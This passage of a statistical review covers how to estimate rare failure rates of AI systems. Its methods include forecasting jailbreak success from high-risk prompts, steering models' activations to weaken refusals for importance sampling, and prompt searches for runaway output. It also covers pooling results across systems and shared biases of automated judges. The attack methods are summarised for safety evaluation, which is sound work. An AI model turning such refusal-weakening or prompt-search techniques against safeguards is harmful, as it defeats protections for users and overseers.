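when n is large, for some constants C and r. On suitable logarithmic scales this is a straight line, which Jones and colleagues fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

Suppose that among 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have success probabilities above one in a million and the top 0.1% have success probabilities above one in 10,000. As n grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each of the next two tenfold increases, it reaches 6.1 and then 4.1. The forecast is then that one prompt in 10,000 will succeed more than 0.2% of the time, and one in 100,000 more than 1.7% of the time.

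In the main experiments, Claude models generated up to 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword, which they could read from the model's token probabilities. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten. The baseline fits a log-normal distribution to −ln p for all the test prompts instead of only the ten with the highest p.

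| Forecast | Extrapolation from the top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest per-prompt probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, from 1,000 test prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

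In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error in forecasting the highest probability fell to 0.17 powers of ten, partly because many of the probabilities were already fairly high. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

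The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and attackers who adapt to the system would violate this. Its forecasts also have no error bars. Perhaps the most important limitation for sparse evaluations is that the method cannot be fitted to a list of 200 passes alone. The evaluator needs token probabilities, or enough samples per prompt to see some failures.

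### Sampling rare failures more often

Importance sampling makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues alter a language model by shifting its internal activations in a direction that weakens refusals. They sample responses from the altered model and weight each harmful one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one:

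estimate = (1/k) Σ h(x) × p_original(x)/p_altered(x),

where k is the number of samples and h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise.

If the original model fails once in 10,000 responses and the altered one fails half the time, 500 samples from the altered model contain about 250 failures. If each failure has a weight of 1/5,000, the estimated failure rate of the original model is 250/500 × 1/5,000, or 0.01%. With 500 samples from the original model, the evaluator would see no failures 95% of the time. In practice the weights vary enormously, and a few responses can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the altered model with the original and tune the mixture to keep the estimates stable.

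Across five language models, the estimates agreed well with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But 10,000 samples are too few to check probabilities far below one in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests that produced no failures in those samples. An estimate such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4 is therefore unverified. Rewording that request raised the estimate to 0.15%, so a very low estimate for one prompt is weak evidence that similar prompts rarely fail.

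Angell and colleagues also used estimates on 30% of 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest risk among unseen prompts. The predictions were accurate, but the random split put rewordings of the same request on both sides, which made the task easier than predicting risk for entirely new requests.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged but changes which partial responses it continues. Suppose there are 100 partial responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and five seem to be heading towards a failure. The algorithm copies some of those five and drops some of the other 95 until each group has 50. The groups keep their total weights of 0.05 and 0.95, divided equally among their members, so each response in the first group now has a weight of 0.001. If ten of those end in failure and none of the others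 do, the estimated failure rate is 1%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the algorithm forms the groups, though poor groups make it noisier. Because every response comes from the original model, an evaluator can reuse the responses after changing the definition of failure. Importance sampling can give very inaccurate estimates after such a change, because the altered model may rarely produce failures of the new kind. Both methods need access to the model's internals and estimate the failure probability for one fixed prompt.

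*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, a method that searches over prompts and needs only the system's responses. RareTrap turns random numbers into 40-token prompts. It tests 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 with the most severe responses, and makes small random changes to them to produce new prompts whose responses are at least as severe. It then repeats the selection. Each round reaches a region one-tenth as probable as the previous one.

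One behaviour they studied was runaway output of at least 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the top tenth of responses exceeded 878 tokens in the first round, 1,719 in the second and 8,118 in the third. In the fourth and last round, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%, from 3,700 tests. The same number of ordinary tests would find about one such response on average. For GPT-5.4, the estimated probability was 1.3%.

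On four combinations of model and behaviour, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons. The method also assumes that a prompt always gets the same response, which wasn't true of the two frontier models.

The choice of prompts affects the estimates more than these errors do. The prompts are strings of tokens that depend on the vocabulary of a second language model, and replacing that model changed some estimates by a factor of more than 50. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the estimated probability of runaway output was 54.5% with one source of prompts and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading the estimates as failure rates in ordinary use. RareTrap also needs a severity score that rises gradually, as output length does. If a failure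 had no milder versions, the score could not guide the search toward it.

### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

Absolute error favours estimates of zero, as in the ProEval comparisons, while relative error on a log scale is infinite for them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score between the two. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the loss is

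∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p.

The loss is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so an estimator does best by reporting its actual estimate. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at p = 0, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, the loss is about the same for an estimate ten times too low as for one ten times too high. At α = 2, the loss for the low estimate is almost five times the loss for the high one.

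Parulekar and Liu compared four ways to estimate how often random inputs make a given token a model's top prediction. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Two importance-sampling methods that search over inputs often returned zero. Of the other two, their new method was closer to the truth on average, while the older one tended to overestimate. At α = 1.5, the new method scored better on two of the three models and roughly the same on the third, but at α = 2 the older one scored better. The choice of estimator, like the alarm threshold for exceedance probabilities, therefore depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Calculating the score requires the true probabilities, so it can be used to rank methods on test problems but not to check an estimate for a new system.

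### Entering the estimates in the pooled model

None of these papers uses its rare-event estimates in a pooled model of several systems, but the mathematics is simple. The evaluator can enter the logit of the estimate as an observation with normal noise. For small probabilities, the noise variance s² is roughly the square of the relative standard error. A relative standard error of 50% gives s² of about 0.25, which is also what four observed failures would give. At a failure rate of 0.01%, it would take about 40,000 ordinary trials to see four failures.

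The system in the earlier example fails 1% of the time but passes 200 trials. If the other systems typically fail 0.1% of the time, with τ = 1 on the logit scale, the pooled estimate from the clean trials alone is 0.08%. If rare-event sampling then gives an estimate of 1% with a relative error of 50%, the pooled estimate rises to 0.5%. The sampling result is evidence about the system itself, so it can correct a mistaken assumption about the population, which the clean trials couldn't do.

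The noise variance has to include every source of error. For an average over prompts, that includes the chance of missing the few prompts that cause most of the failures. Forecasts need a variance based on their past accuracy. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the share of prompts above a threshold were off by an average of 0.76 powers of ten, which implies a variance of at least 3 on the logit scale. With τ = 1, such a forecast would get at most a quarter of the weight. If an estimate is exactly zero, the evaluator should enter the underlying counts instead where possible.

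One can also fit a Gaussian process to the estimates for individual prompts, with each prompt as an input. Algorithms such as Magma, which require normally distributed noise, can then be used even where ordinary trials found no failures.

Pooling can't correct two other errors, however many results are included. Estimates from artificial prompts, like those of RareTrap, describe a different distribution of tests, so they shouldn't be entered as direct measurements of the failure rate. And if the same method or automated judge produces the estimates for every system, they all share its bias. The model would include that bias in the shared mean, and adding more systems would make the wrong value look more certain.

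## Where AI systems are not exchangeable, and how to test for it

Pooling can mislead if the model treats systems as interchangeable when the evaluators know they are not. Exchangeability fails when the correlation between systems, or their expected failure rate, depends on something the evaluators know, such as which systems share a base model. Swapping the labels of a fine-tuned copy and an unrelated system would then change the prior. Correlation alone does not break exchangeability, because the shared-mean prior is exchangeable however high its common correlation.

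### Conditional exchangeability

A prior is conditionally exchangeable if it stays the same when the analyst swaps systems that have the same known attributes. If the attribute is the system's family, one such prior is

f_j(x) = m(x) + g_c(j)(x) + d_j(x),

where c(j) is the family of system j and g_c is a process that all members of family c share. Let the three terms have variances v_m, v_g and v_d at some input. Two systems from the same family then have correlation (v_m + v_g)/(v_m + v_g + v_d), and two from different families have correlation v_m/(v_m + v_g + v_d). If v_g is zero, every pair has the same correlation again.

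Suppose systems A to G are fine-tuned versions of one base model, and H has a different base. On the logit scale, let the variance between families, v_g, be 0.75 and the variance within a family, v_d, be 0.25. Because A to G provide only one example of a base model, the differences among them reflect only v_d. An analyst who ignores the families would therefore conclude that τ = 0.5 and give H's 2 failures in 40 trials a weight of 0.32. But both families also depart from the overall mean, which adds to the difference between H and the others. If the analyst knows the average of the first family but nothing else about the overall mean, the prior variance for H is 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.75. The weight on H's own data then rises to 0.77, and its estimated failure rate rises from 1.7% to 3.5%.

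### How language models' errors correlate

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace and HELM, and counted only questions that both models got wrong, so that two accurate models would not look similar merely because both are usually right. They then regressed each pair's agreement rate on the models' attributes.

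| | HuggingFace | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not available |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

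The high average agreement is compatible with exchangeability, but the effects of developer, architecture and accuracy are not, unless the statistical model conditions on them. On HELM, accuracy matters much more than developer, so an evaluator who groups systems only by company would miss most of the known structure. In a third data set, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, more accurate models again had more strongly correlated errors, but the effect of a shared developer was not clearly different from zero.

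Some of the agreement probably arises because any system is prone to giving certain wrong answers. The regression's standard errors are also likely to be too small, since the 60,726 HuggingFace pairs come from only 349 models and are not independent. But other measures show similar family effects. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports error correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mixture of benchmarks, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one. For *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of 15 open-weight models to judge whether claims were true. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them.

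These differences look small, but they can matter more when errors are rare. If two systems have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both make an error is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

When both error rates are 1%, independent systems would fail together once in 10,000 trials. A correlation of 0.26 makes joint failures 27 times as common, and one of 0.36 makes them 37 times as common. Gorbett and colleagues measured their correlations at much higher error rates, so the same values may not hold at 1%.

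Pairwise correlations also can't determine how often three or more systems fail together. Suppose each of three systems fails half the time. In one case, either none or exactly two fail, and the four possible patterns are equally likely, so all three never fail together. In another, either exactly one or all three fail, again with four equally likely patterns, so all three fail together a quarter of the time. In both cases, the systems are exchangeable and every pair is uncorrelated.

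Chen found that all 67 models studied failed on 17 (5.2%) of the 330 MATH-500 mathematics problems with complete results. A multivariate normal model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%, and an exchangeable model that allows more joint failures in the tail predicted 2.6%. Seventeen problems is a small number, and some might have wrong answer keys, but even the lower confidence limit of 3.0% is above both predictions. A Gaussian process describes dependence only through pairwise covariances, so it may similarly underestimate how often every system fails on the same input.

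### New systems that are stronger than the reference systems

Evaluators often most need an estimate for a new system stronger than any they have tested. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 benchmark prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models. Each method could use the target model's answers to 50 questions and the reference models' answers to every question in the benchmark.

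Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons, repeating each 100 times. In the first, they randomly chose 75% of the models as references and predicted the rest. In the second, they used the weakest 50% as references and predicted the strongest 30%. The table gives average errors in percentage points for five of the methods.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
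|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Item response theory, combined with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The method that worked best for models similar to the reference models cut the error by an average of 42% relative to random sampling, but for stronger models it raised the error by 185% and did worse than random sampling on every benchmark. Adding questions barely helped, because the regression kept applying a relationship learned from weaker models. Ridge regression also shrinks its predictions towards the reference models' average, so it probably underestimated most of the stronger models. In an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, underestimating a new system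 would make it look safer than it is.

AIPW uses the other models only to correct for differences between tested and untested questions:

estimate = observed average + (1 − n/N) × (predicted average on untested questions − predicted average on tested questions).

Suppose a system passes 80% of n = 50 tested questions, out of N = 1,000 in total. A regression on the reference models' answers predicts a pass rate of 70% on the tested questions and 66% on the others. AIPW then gives 80 − (1 − 50/1,000) × (70 − 66) = 76.2%. If the predictions are too low by the same amount on every question, the error cancels.

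Even for stronger models, AIPW beat random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, although its average advantage was only 13%. It has no advantage when a system passes every test, because an ordinary regression with an intercept then predicts a pass everywhere and the estimated failure rate is zero.

Zhang and colleagues also measured similarity to the reference models as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

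where agreement means that two models are both right or both wrong, and the expected value assumes independence. For most methods, errors were larger when similarity was lower. But evaluators can't measure this similarity reliably when failures are rare. If two systems each fail twice on the same 200 questions, their similarity is about 0 with no failures in common, 0.5 with one and 1 with two. A single answer can therefore decide whether pooling looks appropriate.

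Systems with similar average scores can also have different strengths. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many language models do the opposite. A single scale can't rank people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmark scores into one number, but a 2026 extension gives each system and each group of people four ability scores. It ranks frontier models above every human group on scientific knowledge but below domain experts on abstract puzzles.

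Estimating four abilities requires much more data than estimating one. Only 6% of the cells in that table have results, and the fit needed additional assumptions about the order of human groups and successive models. Even then, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six.

### Safeguards, prompts and suspicion

Evaluators sometimes test a system both with and without its safeguards. Suppose half the systems in a table have safeguards and typically fail 1% of the time, while the others typically fail 30% of the time. Within each half, the logits of the failure rates have a standard deviation of 0.5. A single normal distribution with the mean and variance of all the logits is centred on a failure rate of 6%, but almost no system has a failure rate near that.

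For a system with no trials, this population gives a 65% probability that the failure rate exceeds 3%. If the model includes safeguards as an attribute, the probability is 1.3% for a system with them and almost 100% for one without. The single population therefore overestimates this probability for systems with safeguards and underestimates it for systems without them. Because its variance is large, it also pools little information among the systems that are alike.

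Prompts can create similarities that do not come from the underlying models. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a language model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali detected no such groups when sampling each answer independently from one model. They appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. If evaluators use one prompt or set of tools for systems A to D and another for E to H, a difference between the groups could come from the setup or the models. Testing at least some systems with both setups would separate the two explanations.

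The number of trials run on a system can also be evidence about its failure rate. Suppose evaluators run 100 trials on each of systems A to G and find one failure in each. After complaints from users, they run 2,000 trials on H and find 100 failures. With τ = 0.5, H receives 41% of the weight in the estimated group mean, which is 1.9%, compared with 1.2% if every system had equal weight. The formula gives more weight to systems with more precise estimates, but H's estimate is more precise because people already suspected that system.

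If evaluators decide whether to continue testing using only the results already in the model, the likelihood accounts for that decision. It doesn't account for decisions based on complaints, leaked documents or unrecorded pilot tests, which are evidence about H that the model doesn't contain. The analyst should include such information as an attribute, or at least record why each system received its number of trials.

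### A defect in one system

An unexpected defect needn't violate exchangeability. Before seeing any results, evaluators may expect one of eight systems to have a serious fault without knowing which. Their beliefs are symmetrical across the systems, but a normal population distribution with a small τ represents those beliefs badly because it makes any large departure almost impossible. The evaluators then need a different population distribution, such as one with heavier tails, rather than another attribute.

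Ali found such a case when comparing 24 models on multiple-choice questions. After overall skill, the strongest pattern in their errors was a preference for particular answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter, not the content of the answer. The pattern depended on one model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a small excess remained when that model was excluded. Ali removed the part of the pattern that came from guessing by counting a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every rotation.

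In a multi-output Gaussian process, one unusual system could determine a latent process that appears to describe the whole group. An analyst should therefore refit the model leaving out one system at a time and check whether the main patterns remain.

### Errors common to every system

As with the rare-event estimates, a measurement error that affects all systems equally enters the shared mean, where pooling can't reveal it. On the logit scale, let the result for system j be

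y_j = m + d_j + b + noise,

where b is the bias of an automated judge. Adding any number to m and subtracting it from b leaves every result unchanged. The data therefore can't distinguish systems that rarely fail from a judge that rarely notices failures. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a similar result for panels of judges. Judges' scores and disagreements alone can't identify an error that all of them share.

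Suppose a judge misses half of all failures, which lowers every logit by about 0.69 when failures are rare. With τ = 0.5 and about two observed failures per system, the 95% interval for the group mean is about ±1.2 with two systems, ±0.6 with eight and ±0.19 with 84. The interval will usually include the true mean with two systems, but almost never with 84. More generally, Zou and Liu prove in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) that as the number of sources with a fixed shared bias grows, the pooled estimate converges to the wrong value and the probability that its interval contains the truth falls to zero.

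Using several judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates the effective number of independent judges with the same formula as for repeated samples of one prompt, where ρ is now the correlation between the judges' biases. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to 1.1 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. On 51 questions, all nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators.

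Judges from different developers can also have the same bias. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. That figure exaggerates their similarity, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular insight or mistake. All three models also overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is stronger evidence of a shared bias.

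A judge's bias may also differ between systems. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. They also underrated more accurate models. Such errors enter the deviation processes and can look like real differences between families.

To find a bias that the judges share, an evaluator needs outside evidence, such as human labels or a program that checks the result. Afrin and Shihab warn that if this evidence comes from a single reference, the reference's random errors also look like an error shared by all the judges. They propose using two references with independent errors to remove this effect.

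*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) simulated 20 judges with a shared bias and combined their scores with 100 or 400 human labels. The labels corrected the bias well, even when the judges' preferences were the opposite of the humans'. The correction worked less well when the judges were nearly identical and measured something largely unrelated to the humans' preferences.

Finding rare failures that a judge missed requires checking many responses. If 0.1% of the responses the judge passed are really failures, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. An evaluator could improve the odds by checking more of the responses that are most likely to be harmful, then reweighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

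Gorbett and colleagues describe a test that gives a lower bound on shared errors without labels. They give the judges pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two judges each accept both claims in 6 of 100 pairs, then both accepted the false claim in at least 6 pairs. An evaluator could similarly ask a safety judge, in separate prompts, whether a response is harmful and whether it is harmless. But a judge that consistently calls a harmful response harmless would pass this test.

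### Predicting each system from the others

The most direct test of exchangeability is to predict each system's results without using them. For failure counts, the procedure is:

1. Remove all of one system's results and refit the model, including τ.
2. Draw values of the group mean and τ from the posterior, then draw a new system's failure rate from that population.
3. Simulate a failure count for the same number of trials as the removed system had.
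4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and record how often the simulated count is at least as large as the real one.
5. Record the log of the probability that the model gave to the real count, and compare the total over all systems with the totals for other models.

To test how well the model handles a new family, the analyst should hold out the whole family, because a close relative left in the training data would make the prediction too easy. To test how well the model handles stronger systems, the analyst should use it to predict later or stronger systems from earlier or weaker ones, as in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

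With the population fixed at a mean of 1% and τ = 0.5, a new system has an 8.3% chance of failing at least 2 of 40 trials and a 0.5% chance of failing at least 10 of 200. Two failures in 40 trials are therefore little reason to question whether H belongs to the population, but 10 in 200 are good reason. An evaluator who tests all eight systems has eight chances of a false alarm and should allow for this, for example by dividing a 5% limit by eight, which gives about 0.6%.

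The next table shows the power of the test, meaning the chance that it detects a system with a true failure rate of 5%.

| Trials | Failures needed, one system chosen in advance | Power | Failures needed, all eight systems tested | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 32% | 4 | 14% |
| 200 | 7 | 88% | 10 | 55% |

If all the failure rates were ten times lower, the test would need about ten times as many trials for the same power. Uncertainty about the population would reduce the power further. Passing the test with 40 trials is therefore very weak evidence that a system belongs to the group.

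Refitting also needs care when there are few systems. Systems A to G have identical observed rates, so maximum likelihood without H gives τ = 0. The model would then give 10 failures in 200 trials a probability of 0.004%, which greatly overstates the evidence against H. Averaging over τ with a sensible prior avoids this.

### Checking the largest failure rate

A posterior predictive check simulates new data from the fitted model and compares some feature of the simulated and real data. Bayarri and Castellanos (2007), in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, consider the largest group average as that feature, a natural choice for an evaluator worried about one bad system. They warn that the usual check can be extremely conservative because it uses the same data to fit and test the model.

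The analyst can also choose whether to simulate the same systems or new ones. The first option keeps each system's estimated failure rate and draws new counts. H's estimated rate is already high, so another high count is unsurprising. In *Comment*, Gelman (2007) recommends keeping the population parameters but drawing new systems, since the purpose is to check the population. The table applies both options when H has 10 failures in 200 trials, and a low probability is evidence against the model.

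| Simulation | Chance that the largest rate is at least 5% |
|---|---|
| Same eight systems, population fixed in advance | 12% |
| Eight new systems, population fixed in advance | 3.6% |
| Eight new systems, population fitted to A to H by maximum likelihood | 25% |

Drawing new systems makes the check more sensitive, but fitting the population to all eight systems, including H, reverses the gain. H's failures raise τ from 0.5 to 0.6 and the estimated mean from 1% to 1.4%, and H then looks ordinary in the wider population. A high probability in this check is therefore no evidence that H belongs in the population. Another reply to Bayarri and Castellanos, also titled *Comment* (2007), notes that ordinary posterior predictive checks had very low power in their results and suggests cross-validated versions.

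Gelman disagrees with Bayarri and Castellanos, who want such a check to reject a true model at a known rate. He regards all models as wrong and uses checks, preferably graphs, to see where they fit badly. His approach suits an analyst improving a model. An evaluator using the check as an alarm also needs to know how often it gives false alarms and how often it misses a bad system.

### Conflict between the group and a system's own data

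A test for prior-data conflict compares what the group predicts for a system with what the system's own results imply. On the logit scale, the standardized difference is

z = (y_j − μ)/√(τ² + s²),

where the estimates of μ and τ leave out system j. For H, z is 1.9 with 2 failures in 40 and 2.8 with 10 in 200. The normal approximation gives one-sided probabilities of 3% and 0.3%, compared with 8.3% and 0.5% from the counts. With so few failures, the approximation makes the conflict look stronger than it is, so evaluators should use the counts.

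*Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) extends this idea to more complicated models by separating one group at a time from the rest. Its simulation uses five groups of ten observations and changes one group's true value to 15 or 20. These are very large departures, so the simulation doesn't show how well the method works with a handful of failures.

A conflict may come from the prior on the group mean or τ rather than from an unusual system. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) and *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) both describe separate checks for the levels of a hierarchical prior, and the 2019 paper also suggests cross-validated versions for parameters that belong to one group. For failure rates, the analyst can first check whether the overall rate is plausible under the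 prior on the group mean, then whether the differences between systems are plausible under the population distribution. If all eight systems fail far more often than expected, the prior on the group mean is the more likely problem.

### Residuals by family

To test whether families matter, the analyst can calculate z for each system and compare the averages by family. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, the analyst can run a permutation test, which shuffles the family labels many times and counts how often the shuffled families differ at least as much as the real ones. If capability also affects failure rates, the analyst should shuffle labels only among systems of similar capability.

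This test has little power with eight systems. If H is the only member of its family, its label could be assigned to any of the eight, so the probability cannot be below 1/8, or 12.5%. With two families of four, the smallest possible two-sided probability is 2/70, or 2.9%.

Rare failures limit the test's power even if all members of a family are identical. Suppose four systems fail 1% of the time, four others fail 2% of the time, and each is tested 200 times. The expected totals are 8 and 16 failures. With 24 failures in all, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects the difference only if at least 17 are in the worse family, which happens about 40% of the time.

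The analyst can also use results on individual questions, subtracting the predicted failure probability for each question and comparing the correlations of the remaining errors within and across families. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses all the other models to estimate a separate baseline for each pair's agreement on wrong answers. This helps distinguish a similarity specific to the two models from a wrong answer that most models tend to give.

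A single summary of the correlations can hide large differences between pairs of judges. Kohli calculated the effective number of judges as 2.18 by assuming equal correlations, and as 2.16 from the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which doesn't require that assumption. Kohli concluded from this close match that equal correlation was a reasonable assumption. But the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, and the largest eigenvalue depends mainly on their average, so the match is much stronger evidence for about two effective judges than for equal correlation between every pair.

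Published family labels can also be incomplete. Kim and colleagues found that, on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A test based on developers' names would treat them as unrelated, so evaluators should also look for pairs of models with unusually similar answers.

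## Priors that limit borrowing between unlike systems

Tests of exchangeability seldom settle whether a sparsely tested system belongs with the others. An evaluator can instead choose a prior that makes the amount of borrowing depend on how alike the systems are. Some of these priors use facts known beforehand, such as a system's family. Others use the results to estimate which systems are alike, so they can't distinguish an unusual system from one with unlucky results until that system has enough failures of its own.

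### A formal definition of negative transfer

Li and Kontar (2020), in *On Negative Transfer and Structure of Latent Functions in Multi-output Gaussian Processes*, define negative transfer by comparing two predictions for the same system i. One uses the results of all systems. The other uses only the systems related to i, including i itself. If R is the expected loss, such as squared error, the information transfer is

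IT_i = R_i(all systems) − R_i(related systems),

and negative transfer occurs when IT_i is positive. This standard is stricter than a comparison with the system's own data. Pooling everything may beat separate analysis and still count as negative transfer, because a smaller pool would have done better.

To rule out borrowing between unrelated systems, the model must be able to set their covariance to zero at every pair of inputs. In linear coregionalization with a common kernel, each system has a vector of Q loadings, one for each latent process, and two systems have zero covariance only if their vectors are perpendicular. A Q-dimensional space has at most Q mutually perpendicular directions, so M unrelated groups need at least M latent processes. Li and Kontar prove the same condition, Q ≥ M, for convolution models, which smooth the latent processes with separate kernels for each system.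 Their result holds for most commonly used kernels.

One experiment fitted three unrelated functions with 20 points each. The mean squared error was 25 with one latent process, 11 with two and 0.0016 with three, and adding a fourth made almost no difference.

The condition makes zero covariance possible, but the fitting algorithm still has to find it. The shared-mean model can't isolate one system, even though it has more than enough latent processes (J + 1 for J systems). It fixes every system's loading on m at 1, so any two systems have covariance k0, and the analyst can only turn off sharing for all of them at once.

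Evaluators rarely know M, so to get a guarantee they need as many latent processes as systems. A convolution model with N systems, Q latent processes and ω parameters per smoothing kernel has QNω + N parameters. With 84 systems, 84 latent processes and ω = 2, the model has 14,196 parameters, more than five times the number of filled cells in the reduced BenchPress table. When Li and Kontar fitted 50 outputs with 20 latent processes, estimating the 2,050 parameters took about 24 hours and the predictions were poor.

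### Penalties on covariance between systems

Li and Kontar propose two smaller models that predict one target system at a time. In the arrowhead model, each of the other systems shares a latent process with the target, but they share none among themselves. This reduces the number of parameters for 84 systems to 418. The pairwise model fits the target with each other system separately, then combines the predictions, giving less weight to the more uncertain predictions. With 50 outputs, the arrowhead model took about 30 minutes and the pairwise model about 30 seconds, and both predicted better than the full model.

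In both models, the analyst can penalize sharing by adding a term such as λα² to the negative log-likelihood, where α scales the process that two systems share. If sharing doesn't improve the fit enough to offset the penalty, α falls towards zero and the model predicts the two systems independently. For the three unrelated functions, the target's α fell to a few millionths or less.

On exchange rates for ten currencies, scaled to variance 1, the full model had mean squared errors of 0.22 and 0.32 for the two currencies reported, while the smaller models had errors between 0.015 and 0.040. The comparison did not include a separate Gaussian process for each currency, so it shows that too many parameters increased the error but not whether sharing information between currencies reduced it.

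In *Regularized Multi-output Gaussian Convolution Process with Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) criticize pairwise fitting for assessing each source in isolation, and instead penalize all the sources in one joint model. They handle inputs that only some systems have by averaging over a source's extra inputs, which would suit a results table where only some systems use tools.

Penalties that limit borrowing need enough data to work. Analysts usually choose the penalty strength, λ, by cross-validation, and when failures are rare, that choice may depend on two or three held-out failures. Li and Kontar's guarantee for the penalized estimates also applies only as the amount of data grows without limit.

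*A Multi-Output Gaussian Process Regression with Negative Transfer Mitigation* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of penalty. It models two measures of how well groups of simulated drones search an area, with obstacle settings as inputs, to find boundary scenarios, where a small change in the settings causes an abrupt change in performance. The penalty applies to the squared differences between the outputs' own parameters, such as noise levels. It pulls these parameters together early in training and then fades, to keep the optimizer from settling on a solution that fits one output at another's expense.

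On nine test functions with one input, the penalty lowered the root-mean-square error by 7.2% on average compared with an ordinary multi-output model. On nine with several inputs, it lowered the error for seven and raised it by 8% and 13% for the other two. The nine came in three sets, and the first function in each set gave these errors:

| Set | Separate Gaussian processes | Ordinary multi-output model | With the penalty |
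|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.42 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

In all three sets, the penalized model predicted this function worse than a separate Gaussian process did, so negative transfer remained. In the drone simulation, the penalized model produced 319 pairs of boundary scenarios and the ordinary model produced 321. Jiang and colleagues argue that the penalized model's pairs are closer together and more evenly spread, which would locate the boundaries better. The two outputs were measures of the same drones, so the study did not test sharing between different systems.

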